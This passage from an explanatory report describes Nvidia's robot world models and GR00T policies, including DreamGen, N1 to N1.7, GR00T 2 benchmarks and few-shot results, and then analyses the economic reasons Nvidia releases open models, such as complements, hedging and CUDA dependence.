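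| Where actions enter | Added to the signal for the noise level | Separate tokens beside the video |
| Memory when running live | Up to 12 frames | Earlier frames and actions, up to a set limit |
| Final training stage | Self Forcing | Self Forcing |

Nvidia kept DreamDojo's general approach of adapting a Cosmos model to actions and then distilling it for live use. It cites a 2026 paper by Gao and colleagues, presumably *DreamDojo*, as an example of interactive simulation. But the shared techniques don't prove that one model is based on the other, because Self Forcing came from another team and the Bridge version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 already used relative movements. The new recipe doesn't use latent actions, DreamDojo's most distinctive feature.

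The longer memory addresses a weakness of DreamDojo, since Sim-Bimanual can use older frames that show an object that is now hidden, if those frames are still in its memory. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* cautions, however, that replaying recorded actions doesn't test what happens when a policy reacts to the generated video, and that this use needs separate validation. DreamDojo has passed one such test, in which its results tracked the real success rates of fruit-packing policies.

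O'Shei expects Sim-Transfer to be more reliable for checking policies, since a physics engine calculates the contacts and the network only generates the picture. That should prevent a failed grasp from appearing as a success in the video. But it also brings back the manual work and the trouble with soft objects that learned world models were supposed to avoid.

Sim-Bimanual is the natural successor to DreamDojo for new projects with well-supported robots, but its newer base may not predict better. In *WorldOracle*, Cosmos 3 Nano beat DreamDojo-2B in two conditions and lost in the other two. DreamDojo also remains the better-tested way to learn from human video without hand tracking. Cosmos 3 might eventually replace it for that use too, since its inverse dynamics mode can estimate head and hand movements from video alone. A developer could train on ordinary recordings labeled this way, but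 the simulator would then learn any errors in the estimates.

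## GR00T, the robot policies

Cosmos and DreamDojo can predict the result of a movement, but a robot also needs a policy to choose the movement. For its first GR00T policies, Nvidia used video models only to make extra training data. GR00T 2, announced in November 2026, is built on a video model and predicts the next frames and the robot's movements together.

### GR00T N1

GR00T N1, from March 2025, is a vision-language-action model made of two connected networks. *GR00T N1* calls them System 2 and System 1, after psychologists' terms for slow and fast thinking. System 2 is a vision-language model that processes the camera images and the instruction. System 1 is a diffusion transformer, the same general kind of network as in Cosmos, but it generates movements instead of video. The model has 2.2 billion parameters, 1.34 billion of them in the vision-language part.

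If the instruction is to put a pear in a bag, the model works like this:

1. System 2 converts the camera image and the instruction into lists of numbers that represent the pear, the bag and the request. It does this about ten times a second.
2. System 1 starts with random noise in place of the robot's next 16 movements.
3. It removes the noise in four steps, drawing on System 2's output and the robot's current joint positions.
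4. The robot carries out the movements, and the cycle starts again with a new image.

System 1 learns by flow matching, which Cosmos-Predict2.5 also uses for video. If the right value for one joint is 8 and the random starting value is −4, the distance is 12, so a perfect network would add 3 in each of the four steps, giving −1, 2, 5 and then 8.

Starting from noise is useful because a task often has more than one good solution. A robot can reach around a cup on the left or on the right. A network trained to give one answer with the smallest average error might choose a path between the two and knock the cup over. A network that starts from random noise can produce either good path.

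Nvidia trained N1 on recordings of real robots, simulated robots, egocentric human video and synthetic data. The human video had no robot commands, so Nvidia used latent actions instead, as DreamDojo later did. Nvidia's *R²D²*, a digest of the company's robotics research, describes the method, LAPA (latent action pretraining). DreamDojo receives a latent action and predicts the next picture, whereas a policy trained with LAPA receives the picture and an instruction and predicts the latent action. The policy then learns from a small set of robot recordings which commands correspond to which latent actions. Nvidia reports that LAPA learned from more than 181,000 unlabelled videos, performed 6.22% better than earlier models on real tasks and, more impressively, was over 30 times more efficient in pretraining.

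Nvidia generated 780,000 simulated demonstrations, equivalent to 6,500 hours of data, in 11 hours of computing. It also fine-tuned video generators on 88 hours of its own teleoperation recordings and used them to produce 827 hours of new robot video.

Real recordings were still necessary. But in another experiment that NVIDIA describes, policies trained on both real and simulated data outperformed policies trained only on real data by an average of 38%, even with 400 real demonstrations. The researchers found that matching the camera angles and varying the simulated scenes helped more than making the images realistic.

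On the real GR-1 humanoid, N1 succeeded in an average of 76.8% of attempts after fine-tuning, compared with 46.4% for Diffusion Policy, a standard imitation-learning method without N1's broad pretraining. With a tenth of the fine-tuning data, N1 succeeded in 42.6%. Pretraining therefore replaced most of the task-specific recordings, though N1 still needed some for each group of tasks.

### Making demonstrations with DreamGen

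Nvidia developed its use of generated video further in DreamGen, in which a video model invents robot demonstrations. NVIDIA divides the process into four steps:

1. Developers post-train a video model, such as Cosmos-Predict2, on a small set of recordings of their robot, so that it learns what the robot looks like and how it moves.
2. They give the model a picture of a scene and an instruction, and it generates a video of the robot carrying out the instruction.
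3. A second model estimates the robot's actions from the finished video. It can be a latent action model or an inverse dynamics model, which takes two frames and estimates the commands that would lead from one to the other.
4. The developers train a policy on the video and the estimated actions, much as they would on a human operator's recordings.

A developer could photograph a robot beside a watering can and ask for a video of the robot watering a plant. If the video is good, it gives the policy a demonstration of watering that no person performed with the robot.

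DreamDojo uses a world model for a different purpose:

| | DreamGen | DreamDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A picture and an instruction | A picture and a series of movements |
| Source of the actions | Estimated from the finished video | Supplied by a policy or an operator |
| Main use | Training a policy | Testing and steering a policy |
| Effect of a false video | The policy learns a bad movement | The developer misjudges the policy |

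DreamDojo's tendency to turn failures into successes is a drawback when a developer tests a policy. The same tendency would mostly be an advantage in DreamGen, because developers want demonstrations of the task going well. But some of those successes may be physically impossible. If the watering can floats into the gripper, the policy may learn to close the gripper a few centimetres short of the can. The estimated actions can also be wrong, and a policy trained on a realistic video with the wrong joint angles can still learn the wrong movements.

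To test whether better video leads to better policies, the researchers built a benchmark called DreamGen Bench and used it to compare the video models Cosmos, WAN 2.1, Hunyuan and CogVideoX. AI judges and human annotators checked whether the videos followed the instructions, and AI tools rated the physics. Models with higher scores produced data that led to better results on real manipulation tasks. This is encouraging, but a comparison of four models gives little evidence for choosing between two with nearly the same score.

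Nvidia used a workflow based on DreamGen to make training data for the next GR00T model. The company says this took 36 hours, and that collecting such data by hand would have taken almost three months.

### From N1.5 to N1.7

That model was N1.5, released in June 2025. According to NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025), it followed language instructions on the GR-1 robot 93.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for N1. This may be partly because Nvidia kept the parameters of the vision-language part fixed this time, so that training the model to control movement did not damage its ability to process words and pictures.

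The researchers also compared the two models on 12 tasks that required new kinds of action. N1.5 succeeded in 38.3% of attempts and N1 in 13.1%. N1 mostly repeated the pick-and-place movements from its training data. The DreamGen videos probably helped N1.5, but it had other improvements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the videos' effect.

N1.5 was also the first GR00T model trained to predict something about the future. During training, its action network had to predict an embedding, or compact numerical summary, of a later camera image. NVIDIA chose this over generating the future frames. Predicting an embedding takes much less computation, and the embedding can leave out details such as the grain of the table. This training can also use human video without separate recordings of the person's movements.

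N1.6 followed at the end of 2025, with twice as many layers in its action network. For most robots, it predicted movements relative to the current position, as DreamDojo does, instead of absolute joint angles.

For N1.7, in 2026, Nvidia relied much more on human video. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while trackers recorded their hands. Nvidia reports that increasing this video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion. It calls this the first scaling law for robot dexterity, a predictable relation between the amount of data and the result. The relation was useful in planning the next model, but "law" is a strong word for a trend that one team measured over a twentyfold range.

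DreamDojo's tests showed a much weaker effect, with most of the gain coming from the first 55 hours. Both results can be right because they measured different things. DreamDojo's scores measured errors in pixels, most of which belong to things that hardly move, while N1.7's measured whether the robot completed the task. An error of a few millimetres at the fingertips barely changes a pixel score, but it can stop a screw from going into its hole.

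### Why build a policy on a video model

Up to N1.7, the GR00T models were vision-language-action models. With camera images $o$, an instruction $c$ and movements $a$, such a model learns

$$p(a \mid o, c)$$

the probability of each possible movement in that situation. Every training example needs an action, or at least an estimate of one. A world action model also predicts the future frames, $o'$:

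$$p(o', a \mid o, c) = p(o' \mid o, c)\;p(a \mid o, o', c)$$

The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any robot. It is useful because it separates the two parts of the problem that Ye and colleagues distinguish. A model can learn much of the first factor, what the scene will look like next, from human video without any robot commands. Once the future frames are known, the instruction adds little to the second factor, the choice of movements, so this part should be similar for untying a shoelace and for packing fruit. Recordings of one task can then help with another.

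Ye and colleagues tested the idea with DreamZero, a world action model with 14 billion parameters. On real robots, it generalised to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as the best vision-language-action models in their comparison. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots, without recorded actions, improved its performance on unseen tasks by more than 42% in relative terms. The second result supports the argument more directly, because video without actions can only have taught the model what should happen.

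DreamZero generates its frames and movements together. After the robot moves, the system replaces the predicted frames with the frames the camera recorded, then predicts again. Its errors therefore don't accumulate as they do in DreamDojo, which has to continue from its own predicted frames.

The design has its own weaknesses. In DreamZero's tests, the robot tended to do whatever the predicted video showed, so a bad prediction led to a bad movement. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* lists poor depth perception as another problem. Most training video comes from a single camera, and a robot may reach too far or stop short even when the predicted video looks right. The page also says that moving to a new robot still takes fine-tuning, and that transfer between very different bodies remains unsolved.

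Generating pictures also makes a policy slower, since it takes far more computation than generating joint angles alone. DreamZero needed heavy optimisation to reach seven predictions per second.

### GR00T 2

NVIDIA says GR00T 2 is based on the DreamZero research. 易 explains that when the robot pushes a part into a slot, a single diffusion transformer has to predict both how the arm moves and what happens when the part touches the slot.

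Nvidia pretrained it on three kinds of recording:

| Recording | Hours | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric human video | 403,000 | 92.3% |
| People using handheld grippers | 10,000 | 2.3% |
| Teleoperated robots | 23,500 | 5.4% |

A handheld gripper is a robot-style gripper that a person carries and operates. The recording shows the same kind of tool that the robot will use, but no robot is needed to make it. The table gives shares of hours, which may differ considerably from shares of training examples, as they did in DreamDojo.

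The human video is nine times DreamDojo's total and about 20 times what N1.7's scaling test used. In a reported controlled comparison, adding more human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. The progress score gives partial credit, for example when a robot picks up a plug but can't insert it. The result supports Nvidia's decision to collect so much video, but it doesn't show how a vision-language-action model would have done with the same recordings.

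GR00T 2 and DreamDojo both start from Cosmos models, which also creates a problem for testing. If GR00T 2 wrongly predicts that a loose grasp will hold, a simulator trained on similar video could show it holding. N1.5, the policy in DreamDojo's fruit-packing test, had a different kind of base, so the high correlation between simulated and real results in that test may not carry over to GR00T 2. Developers would need to repeat the comparison.

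### Learning tasks from a few demonstrations

Nvidia's main test covered 50 tasks that the robot had not performed before. Without any demonstrations of them, Docca reports, GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 at least once. The average success rates are less flattering at the start and rise quickly:

| Demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 71% |
| Five | 95% |

The robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks (80%) at least once, but only 40% of its attempts succeeded. If every task had the same number of attempts, its success rate on those 40 tasks averaged 50%, because it never completed the other ten. A robot that fails about half the time at tasks it can do isn't ready for a factory, but it is a good candidate for a little more training.

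Nvidia ran these tests itself, and its announcement doesn't give the number of attempts. This matters most for the phrase "at least once". If a robot has a probability $p$ of completing a task, its chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A robot with a 5% success rate has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 64% chance in twenty. A tester can therefore raise the number of completed tasks by allowing more attempts, without improving the robot.

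The averages are more reliable. They can't come from a single pass-or-fail attempt at each task, because 71% of 50 is not a whole number. With two attempts per task, 100 in all, the usual margin of error on the 71% would be about nine percentage points. The gains from 40% to 71% and then to 95% are much larger than that. How well the gains would hold on 50 other tasks depends on how Nvidia picked these.

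The improvement requires little robot data or training time. According to 易, five demonstrations amount to less than three minutes of robot data, and light fine-tuning takes about half an hour on one RTX 5090 graphics card. An average demonstration therefore lasts under 36 seconds, so these are short tasks. N1 needed far more recordings to become reliable, but on other tasks, and Nvidia's announcement has no results for N1.7 on the new ones. Even a comparison with N1.7 would not show how much of the improvement came from GR00T 2's design and how much from the amount of human video, because both changed.

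Some demonstrations came from people or other machines, and Nvidia calls the ability to learn from them X-Adapt. In one experiment, people showed how to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it. The robot then completed the task in 65% of attempts, without any teleoperated recordings of it. In another experiment, a YAM arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after learning the task only from handheld-gripper demonstrations. 易 notes that the robot still needs some general recordings of its own movements. This fits the equation above, where human video can supply the first factor but only the robot's own data can fully supply the second.

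### Longer jobs

A policy can fail at many points in a job with many steps, and GR00T 2 may not detect that it has dropped a part. Nvidia therefore put a reasoning model above it to plan the work and check progress, while GR00T 2 grasps and inserts the parts. If something goes wrong, the reasoning model can call other tools to deal with the problem and then continue.

Nvidia tested this by having a robot assemble three kinds of toy, with 100 attempts at each. GR00T 2 alone succeeded 71 to 84 times, depending on the toy. With the reasoning model, it succeeded 97 or 98 times. One independent second try would have raised the lowest rate from 71% to about 92%, so the supervision must have done more than give the robot another try, for instance by catching errors before they spoiled the toy. This is GR00T 2's best-documented robot result, though it covers only three objects.

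智东西's *机器人开始自己学技能，AI帮忙搞研发！具身智能迎来新拐点* (2026) describes a similar demonstration with an outside model. At CoRL, the robotics conference where Nvidia launched GR00T 2, Jim Fan showed a robot sorting rubbish with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra identified the items, worked out what the task required and gave visual guidance, while GR00T 2 controlled the robot. Fan argued that the skills a robot needs should be easy to learn from demonstrations and easy for a reasoning model to direct.

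### Benchmarks and rivals

Docca says GR00T 2 ranks among the top three vision-language-action and world action models on four benchmarks, with "multiple leaderboard wins". All four test policies in simulation:

- **RoboCasa365** has 365 everyday household tasks in simulated kitchens.
- **RoboLab** measures how well policies handle different levels of difficulty and different wordings. *Cosmos 3* explains that it gives each task a vague, a default and a specific instruction. RoboLab-120 is its set of 120 tasks.
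- **RoboDojo** has 42 tasks for two-armed robots. Despite the similar name, it is a benchmark for policies, whereas DreamDojo is a world model.
- **MolmoSpaces**, from the Allen Institute for AI, tests robots in a large collection of simulated indoor scenes.

The announcement doesn't include scores or identify the leaderboards GR00T 2 won, so the size of any lead is unknown. Still, a model tuned to one benchmark would struggle to place in the top three on four separate ones. Nvidia has an advantage on RoboLab because it hosts that leaderboard on its own website.

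FLUX 3 Action, the smaller world action model from Black Forest Labs, had set the record on RoboLab-120 in September. A second developer's success with the same approach is good evidence that it works, at least in simulation. But Google DeepMind has kept to the older approach. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the company's newest robot policy one day after GR00T 2's launch and called it a vision-language-action model.

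General-purpose models are a less expected source of competition, and Nvidia's ranking leaves them out because it covers only models made for robots. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the same day as GR00T 2. 易 lists these results for such models:

| Benchmark | Model | Success or score |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.9% |
| RoboDojo | GPT-6 Astra | 29.8% |
| RoboDojo | Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% |
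| RoboLab-120 | GPT-6 Astra, with agent software | 74.8% |

Anthropic measured the RoboDojo scores and says Fable 5.2 beat most policies trained specifically for robots. The RoboLab result comes from an Nvidia study published in October, in which Astra outperformed several specialised policies. Nvidia had little commercial reason to favour a general model over robot policies, which makes the result more convincing.

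These scores weaken the claim that a robot needs a video-based policy to handle new tasks. A model that is good at reasoning about what it sees can apparently do well in a simulator without one. But Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to decide on each action, which is fine in a simulator that waits but too slow for a real robot to keep hold of a slipping object.

Nvidia made a lighter version, GR00T 2 Turbo, for robots that have to react quickly. It runs on the Jetson Thor computer inside a Unitree G1 humanoid and takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction, roughly 150 times faster than Astra. A faster controller turns each prediction into movements of the whole body. At eight predictions a second, Turbo can correct a grasp while the fingers are still closing, and the slower reasoning model can be used to choose what to pick up next.

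## Reasons a chip company might give models away

Nvidia spends heavily on models it gives away. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that the company planned to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, citing a filing with the US financial regulator. That sum covers robotics models as well as others, including Nvidia's Nemotron family of language models. Nvidia can easily afford the average of about $5.2 billion a year, since it reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter alone.

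There are four main explanations for why Nvidia gives models away, and they could all be true. Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning research, says that Nvidia learns what chips to design by building models, and that every team that adopts an open model may become a buyer of computing. Outside observers add that open models keep developers dependent on Nvidia's software and are a hedge against large customers that make their own chips.

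### Learning what chips to design

The first reason Catanzaro gave in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview about Nemotron published on 4 February 2026, concerns chip design. Nvidia's chips speed up only a few kinds of calculation, so the company has to decide which kinds to favour. Its designers need to know, for example, how precisely a model has to store each number, and whether developers will use models in which many of the numbers are zero, because the chips can process those models faster.

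Nvidia can't learn these things by asking its customers. Catanzaro said that AI companies spend a lot to find them out and guard the answers closely. Nvidia therefore trains large models itself, which he called "a business decision" and essential to the company's future. About 500 people were working more or less full-time on Nemotron at the time.

According to ByteByteGo, a technology newsletter that interviewed Catanzaro later in 2026, one result was that Nvidia trained its larger models with four bits per number from the start. Most developers train a model with fairly precise numbers and compress them afterwards, which loses some accuracy. Four-bit calculations need less memory and power, but four bits can represent only 16 values, so rounding errors could easily have ruined the training. The researchers took the risk because they knew that Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips,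 would be fast at four-bit arithmetic.

In that case, knowledge of the chip influenced the model, but Catanzaro's argument also requires models to influence chip design. Kari Briski, Nvidia's vice president for generative AI software, told *Wired* that they do. As quoted by The Decoder, she said Nvidia builds models partly "to stretch our systems", testing storage and networking as well as chips, and uses what it learns to plan new hardware.

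These examples come from data centres. Nvidia could learn different things from robot models, such as how much onboard memory a policy needs and how quickly it has to respond. GR00T 2 Turbo, which runs on a Jetson Thor, is an obvious test case for the next Jetson. But neither Catanzaro nor Briski gives an example of a robot model that led to a change in a chip.

The argument is also a better explanation of why Nvidia builds models than of why it publishes them, since the company could learn a lot from models it kept to itself. According to ByteByteGo, Catanzaro answers that researchers can easily fool themselves about a private model, whereas outside users quickly find the faults in a published one.

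Jonathan Cohen, Nvidia's vice president of applied research, gave another reason in *What Open Source Teaches Us About Making AI Better*, an NVIDIA podcast episode from 24 September 2025. Customers get the benefit of a faster chip by buying it, but Nvidia has no physical product that would give them the benefit of a better mix of training data, so it has to publish the data and the method. Catanzaro said on the same podcast that improvements to Nemotron's data had made pretraining four times as fast. Customers who use that data get more out of the same chips, which makes the chips better value for money.

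### More developers, more buyers

Catanzaro's second reason is that Nvidia works with AI companies of every size and in every industry, so it can profit from almost any growth in AI. He told Interconnects that this benefit is "not automatic". ByteByteGo, whose article also covers Cosmos and GR00T, reports the same reasoning and his remark that the open models are not charity.

Shares in Nvidia and other chip companies fell after Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, a cheap and very capable open model. Investors feared that the world would need fewer chips if models became so efficient. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed soon afterwards, on 21 July 2026. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* quotes him as saying, "Free AI should be great for chips." In the same interview, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *As Washington panics about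 Chinese AI*, he said that good AI leads to more use "wherever it comes from", and that more use means Nvidia sells more computers.

A more efficient model needs less computing for each task, which lowers demand for chips, but it also makes more tasks worth doing. Nvidia gains only if the number of tasks grows faster than the computing per task shrinks.

Nvidia's own posts focus more on the benefits to users. On 21 October, Briski (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* that organisations can customise the models with local data and run them on infrastructure they control. To do this, an organisation has to buy or rent computers, which the post does not mention.

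Nvidia has to promote open models without alienating OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models and are also its customers. At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, Jensen Huang said the future was "proprietary and open" (Briski, *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*). Huang resigned in November, and on an earnings call on the 17th, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, restated Nvidia's commitment to open models, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026). Kress said that weekly use of models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, had grown 35-fold in a year.

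### The economics of complements

In economic terms, Catanzaro's second reason treats models and chips as complements, meaning that when one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. If flights to Miami get cheaper, for example, more people fly there and need hotel rooms, so hotel owners benefit.

That example comes from Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky that popularized the idea in the software industry. Spolsky argued that large companies were paying programmers to write free software because "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements", which means making them so interchangeable that nobody can charge much for them. IBM, for instance, was turning into a consulting company, and businesses that spent less on software would have more to spend on consultants.

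The following robotics example uses invented numbers. Suppose 100 companies each have an idea for a robot. The finished robot would be worth $100,000 to the first company, $200,000 to the second, and so on up to $10 million for the last. Each project needs $3 million of Nvidia computers and $1 million of other work, such as post-training. It also needs a pretrained robot model, which would cost each company $4 million to develop. A company goes ahead only if its robot is worth more than the total cost.

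Without a free model, a project costs $8 million, so only the 20 companies with the most valuable ideas go ahead. If Nvidia gives a model away, the cost falls to $4 million and 60 companies go ahead. Nvidia's computer sales triple, from $60 million to $180 million. If half of each sale is profit, its profit on computers rises from $30 million to $90 million. After spending $40 million to develop the model, Nvidia is $20 million better off.

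A free download doesn't make the whole project free. Spolsky points out that economists count the time spent setting up software and learning to use it as part of its price. In the example, these costs are part of the $1 million for other work. Nvidia can reduce them too, by publishing training recipes and data or by making a model easier to adapt. If GR00T 2 really needs only five demonstrations for a new task, that could matter to a small company as much as the free weights.

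### Why the price is zero

In this example, Nvidia would earn more by charging for the model. At a price of $2 million, 40 companies would go ahead. Nvidia would make $60 million on the computers and $80 million on the model, leaving $100 million after development costs. If it gave the model away, it would have only $50 million left. Selling more computers is therefore a reason for a chip company to make its models cheap, but the company needs a further reason to make them free.

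Lerner and Tirole write in *The Economics of Technology Sharing* (2004) that a company should release its software if the extra profit on a complementary product is greater than the profit it gives up on the software. They compare this to giving away razors to sell blades, and argue that a company is most tempted to do it when its software trails the market leader and earns little anyway.

Because of competition, Nvidia could lose very little by giving its models away. If companies can download a similar model from Alibaba for free, nobody will pay Nvidia $2 million for one. The two companies' models are similar enough for each company to build on the other's, as Nvidia did with Cosmos 3 and Alibaba did with RynnWorld-Latent.

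But then it's unclear why Nvidia should pay for models at all. If Alibaba's free model were good enough to get all 60 projects started, Nvidia could sell the same computers without spending $40 million. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and Lerner and Tirole expect it to limit what companies spend on open-source projects. Jensen Huang has said that good AI helps Nvidia wherever it comes from, which makes Nvidia's spending even harder to explain, because it implies that Nvidia can profit from models that other companies give away.

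Under this theory, Nvidia's spending makes sense if its models lead to projects that other free models would not. Catanzaro made a similar point in February 2026, saying that closed models were doing well but the open ecosystem needed "some more energy", so Nvidia had increased its efforts. Other reports describe gaps that Nvidia could fill. Constellation Research's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 3 open models to enable multi-agent systems* (2025) noted that Meta had not updated its open Llama models and might be turning to closed ones. The Decoder wrote that the major AI labs had largely stayed out of robotics, which would make Nvidia's contribution more important there than in language models.

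The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia* (2026) argues that Nvidia may be the only company that can afford to give its models away, because it earns the money back by selling AI systems. A company that makes its living from selling models has no other product to cover the expense.

### When the model runs on a rival's chips

So far, every company in the example has bought its computers from Nvidia. Now suppose the free model runs equally well on a rival's chips. The 20 companies that would have gone ahead anyway stay with Nvidia, because their engineers already know its software. Half of the 40 new companies buy from the rival.

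| | No free model | Free model, all buy Nvidia | Free model, half of new projects buy a rival's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Projects using Nvidia computers | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Profit on computers (millions of dollars) | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Cost of developing the model (millions of dollars) | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Left over (millions of dollars) | 30 | 50 | 20 |

The free model is just as useful to robot companies as before, but Nvidia is now worse off than if it had never made one. In general, developing and releasing the model pays if

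$$s\,(n_1-n_0)\,m > F$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of projects without and with the free model, $s$ is Nvidia's share of the new projects, $m$ is its profit per project and $F$ is the cost of developing the model. With 40 new projects, a profit of 1.5 million dollars on each and a development cost of 40 million, Nvidia needs a share of more than two-thirds. It can accept some sales by rivals as long as it keeps most of the new business.

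The comparison leaves out the effect of lower prices, which could hurt Nvidia more. If buyers can switch chips freely, Nvidia may have to charge less, which would also reduce its profit on the original 20 projects. Spolsky accused Sun Microsystems of making this mistake. Sun sold computers, but it also promoted Java, a system that let the same program run on any maker's computer, so customers had less reason to pay extra for Sun's.

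Spolsky also thought that makers of graphics chips, as Nvidia mainly was in 2002, were in a weak position. Microsoft's DirectX software let games run on many kinds of graphics chip, which made the chips easier to replace. The chipmakers could hardly make games easier to replace, because someone who wants to play *Halo* won't accept another game instead. But a robot developer wants a model that does the job and can often start from any of several, so a chip company has a better chance of making models cheap than it had with games.

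### A hedge against large customers

Nvidia's biggest customers have the most to gain from making their own chips. *英伟达开源战略升级* (鲍奕龙, August 2026) uses Nvidia's quarterly report to show how much of its revenue depends on a few buyers. Three direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of revenue in the quarter to 26 April, or 54% together. Some of them may be computer makers or distributors that sell to many others, so use of the chips is probably less concentrated than sales. Still, several large users have alternatives. Amazon says nearly a million of its own Trainium 2 chips run Anthropic's Claude models, and Google designs chips for training and running AI.

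鲍奕龙 argues that closed models make the problem worse because they concentrate demand in a few laboratories and cloud companies, which can bargain over prices. Once such a company runs the same kind of model at an enormous scale, it can save money with a chip made for that work. Thousands of companies with different models would be safer customers, because few of them could afford to design a chip, and a chip made for one model might do badly on another. If the models also change every few months, flexible chips with well-developed software have a further advantage.

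Open models could help create that kind of market because a hospital or a robot maker could train its own version and run it on its own machines instead of paying a laboratory for access. But 鲍奕龙 adds that the models have to be good enough for serious work, since businesses won't pay for many computers to run a model that is only interesting for research.

In *The Bigger Bet Behind Nvidia's $12.9 Billion Hugging Face Deal*, published on 28 August, Booth (2026) similarly wrote that buying Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, could help Nvidia hedge against its biggest customers building their own chips. Nvidia's executives haven't described their models this way in the statements above, though The Decoder reports that Catanzaro told *Wired* a "diverse and strong" ecosystem was in Nvidia's interest.

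One weakness of this hedge is that Amazon and Google can also download open models, run them on their own chips, and rent them out to the same hospital or robot maker. Open models therefore protect Nvidia only if smaller companies buy its computers or rent them from someone else. The strategy may work better for robots than for chatbots, because a robot can't rely entirely on a distant data centre and needs a computer on board.

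### CUDA and dependence on Nvidia's software

CUDA is Nvidia's software layer for programming its graphics chips to do other calculations, such as training a neural network. Nvidia doesn't charge for it, but supports it only on Nvidia hardware. Both the company and its critics cite CUDA as the precedent for the open models.

Catanzaro recalls that in 2006 he was a graduate student at Berkeley, working on machine learning with another kind of programmable chip. David Kirk, then Nvidia's chief scientist, visited and suggested that the students try CUDA. Catanzaro rewrote one part of a program in about 15 minutes, and it ran about 200 times faster than his version for an ordinary processor, so he switched. Other researchers later used Nvidia's chips to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the boom in deep learning. According to ByteByteGo, Catanzaro says CUDA took more than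 a decade to become widely recognized, and he expects open models to follow the same path.

Critics start from the same facts. A student learns CUDA because it is free and useful, then takes that knowledge to a job. Lerner and Tirole call this an "alumni effect" when they discuss open-source code in universities. The employer's programs come to rely on CUDA, and other companies write tools for it. By then, a rival chip has to be much cheaper or faster before anyone will rewrite and retest that software. AMD, another chipmaker, has a competing layer called ROCm but needs to persuade developers to switch.

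The Decoder calls Nvidia's spending on open models a way to keep developers "locked into Nvidia's hardware ecosystem". TechNewsWorld made the point more favourably in its coverage of Nemotron 3, which Nvidia launched in December 2025. It said the models draw researchers and companies into Nvidia's "software orbit" and make its platform the default place for new AI work.

In an interview for Interconnects, Nathan Lambert told Catanzaro that Nvidia has an obvious business reason to make sure open models and research work well with CUDA, because it gains a great advantage over AMD if most research happens on its chips. Catanzaro replied that Nvidia welcomes competition and isn't thinking about how to prevent it. He also said that the company is "very self-interested" in staying close to researchers. His answer is compatible with Lambert's point, since close contact with researchers could give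 Nvidia the same advantage even if it doesn't intend to shut rivals out.

A second precedent, Megatron, is closer to the open models. Nvidia made this free software for training large language models to disprove other companies' claim in 2017 that the transformer, then a new kind of neural network, could only be made without Nvidia's chips. Catanzaro says that Nvidia doesn't need to control the field but wants to show its products "in the best light". Free software like this can promote a chip even if nobody becomes dependent on the software.

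The comparison with CUDA is limited, because any chip with enough memory and suitable software can run a model's weights. If open models create dependence, it has to come from what surrounds the weights, such as code that calls CUDA directly, number formats that only Nvidia's chips process quickly, or tools designed for robots with an onboard Jetson. A developer who uses GR00T with Isaac Lab and Omniverse would have much more to replace than one who downloads only the weights.

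### What to look for

Each explanation leads to different expectations about Nvidia's licences, hardware requirements, sales and users:

| If the reason is | Licences and published files | Hardware requirements | Sales | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what to design | Terms that let outsiders test the models and report faults | Models try out new chip features early, and later chips reflect what Nvidia learned | No particular effect from the free models | Nvidia uses the models heavily itself and responds to outside users |
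| Creating buyers | Free commercial use, with the data and code needed to adapt the models | Easy to run; support for rival chips is acceptable | More robotics sales, especially to new customers | Companies adapt the models and put them into products |
| Hedging against large customers | Permission to modify the models and run them privately | Models fit computers that smaller companies can buy | The largest customers' share of revenue falls | Many companies in different industries and countries |
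| Dependence on Nvidia's software | Limits to Nvidia hardware, or open weights with essential software kept closed | Models run only on Nvidia chips, or much better on them | Customers stay even when rivals charge less | Developers use the models together with Nvidia's other tools, and few move them to other chips |

A permissive licence would prevent only the crudest form of dependence, in which Nvidia forbids people to use other chips. A company that wanted developers to rely on its tools would also choose such a licence. Lerner and Tirole explain that an open licence reassures users that the owner can't withdraw the software later, and that it can ease small companies' fears that a powerful supplier will take advantage of them. Developers who trust Nvidia's terms may commit to its software more readily.

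Hardware requirements can better help show which explanation is right. If Nvidia mainly wants to create buyers, it can tolerate models that run well on AMD's chips as long as it still wins most of the new business, but such models would undermine a plan to keep users dependent on Nvidia. Code that works only on Nvidia chips doesn't prove there is such a plan, because Nvidia's engineers naturally write and test for the machines they have. Removing support for other chips, or turning down outside help in adding it, would be stronger evidence.

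Sales are the hardest evidence to interpret. Robotics revenue could rise because companies want robots for reasons unrelated to the free models, and it could stay low for years even if the strategy is working, as Catanzaro's comparison with CUDA implies. The best evidence would be customers who started with a free Nvidia model and then bought Nvidia computers they wouldn't otherwise have bought. Download counts can't identify those customers, since one user may download a model many times and another may never run it.

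## What the licences, code and data allow

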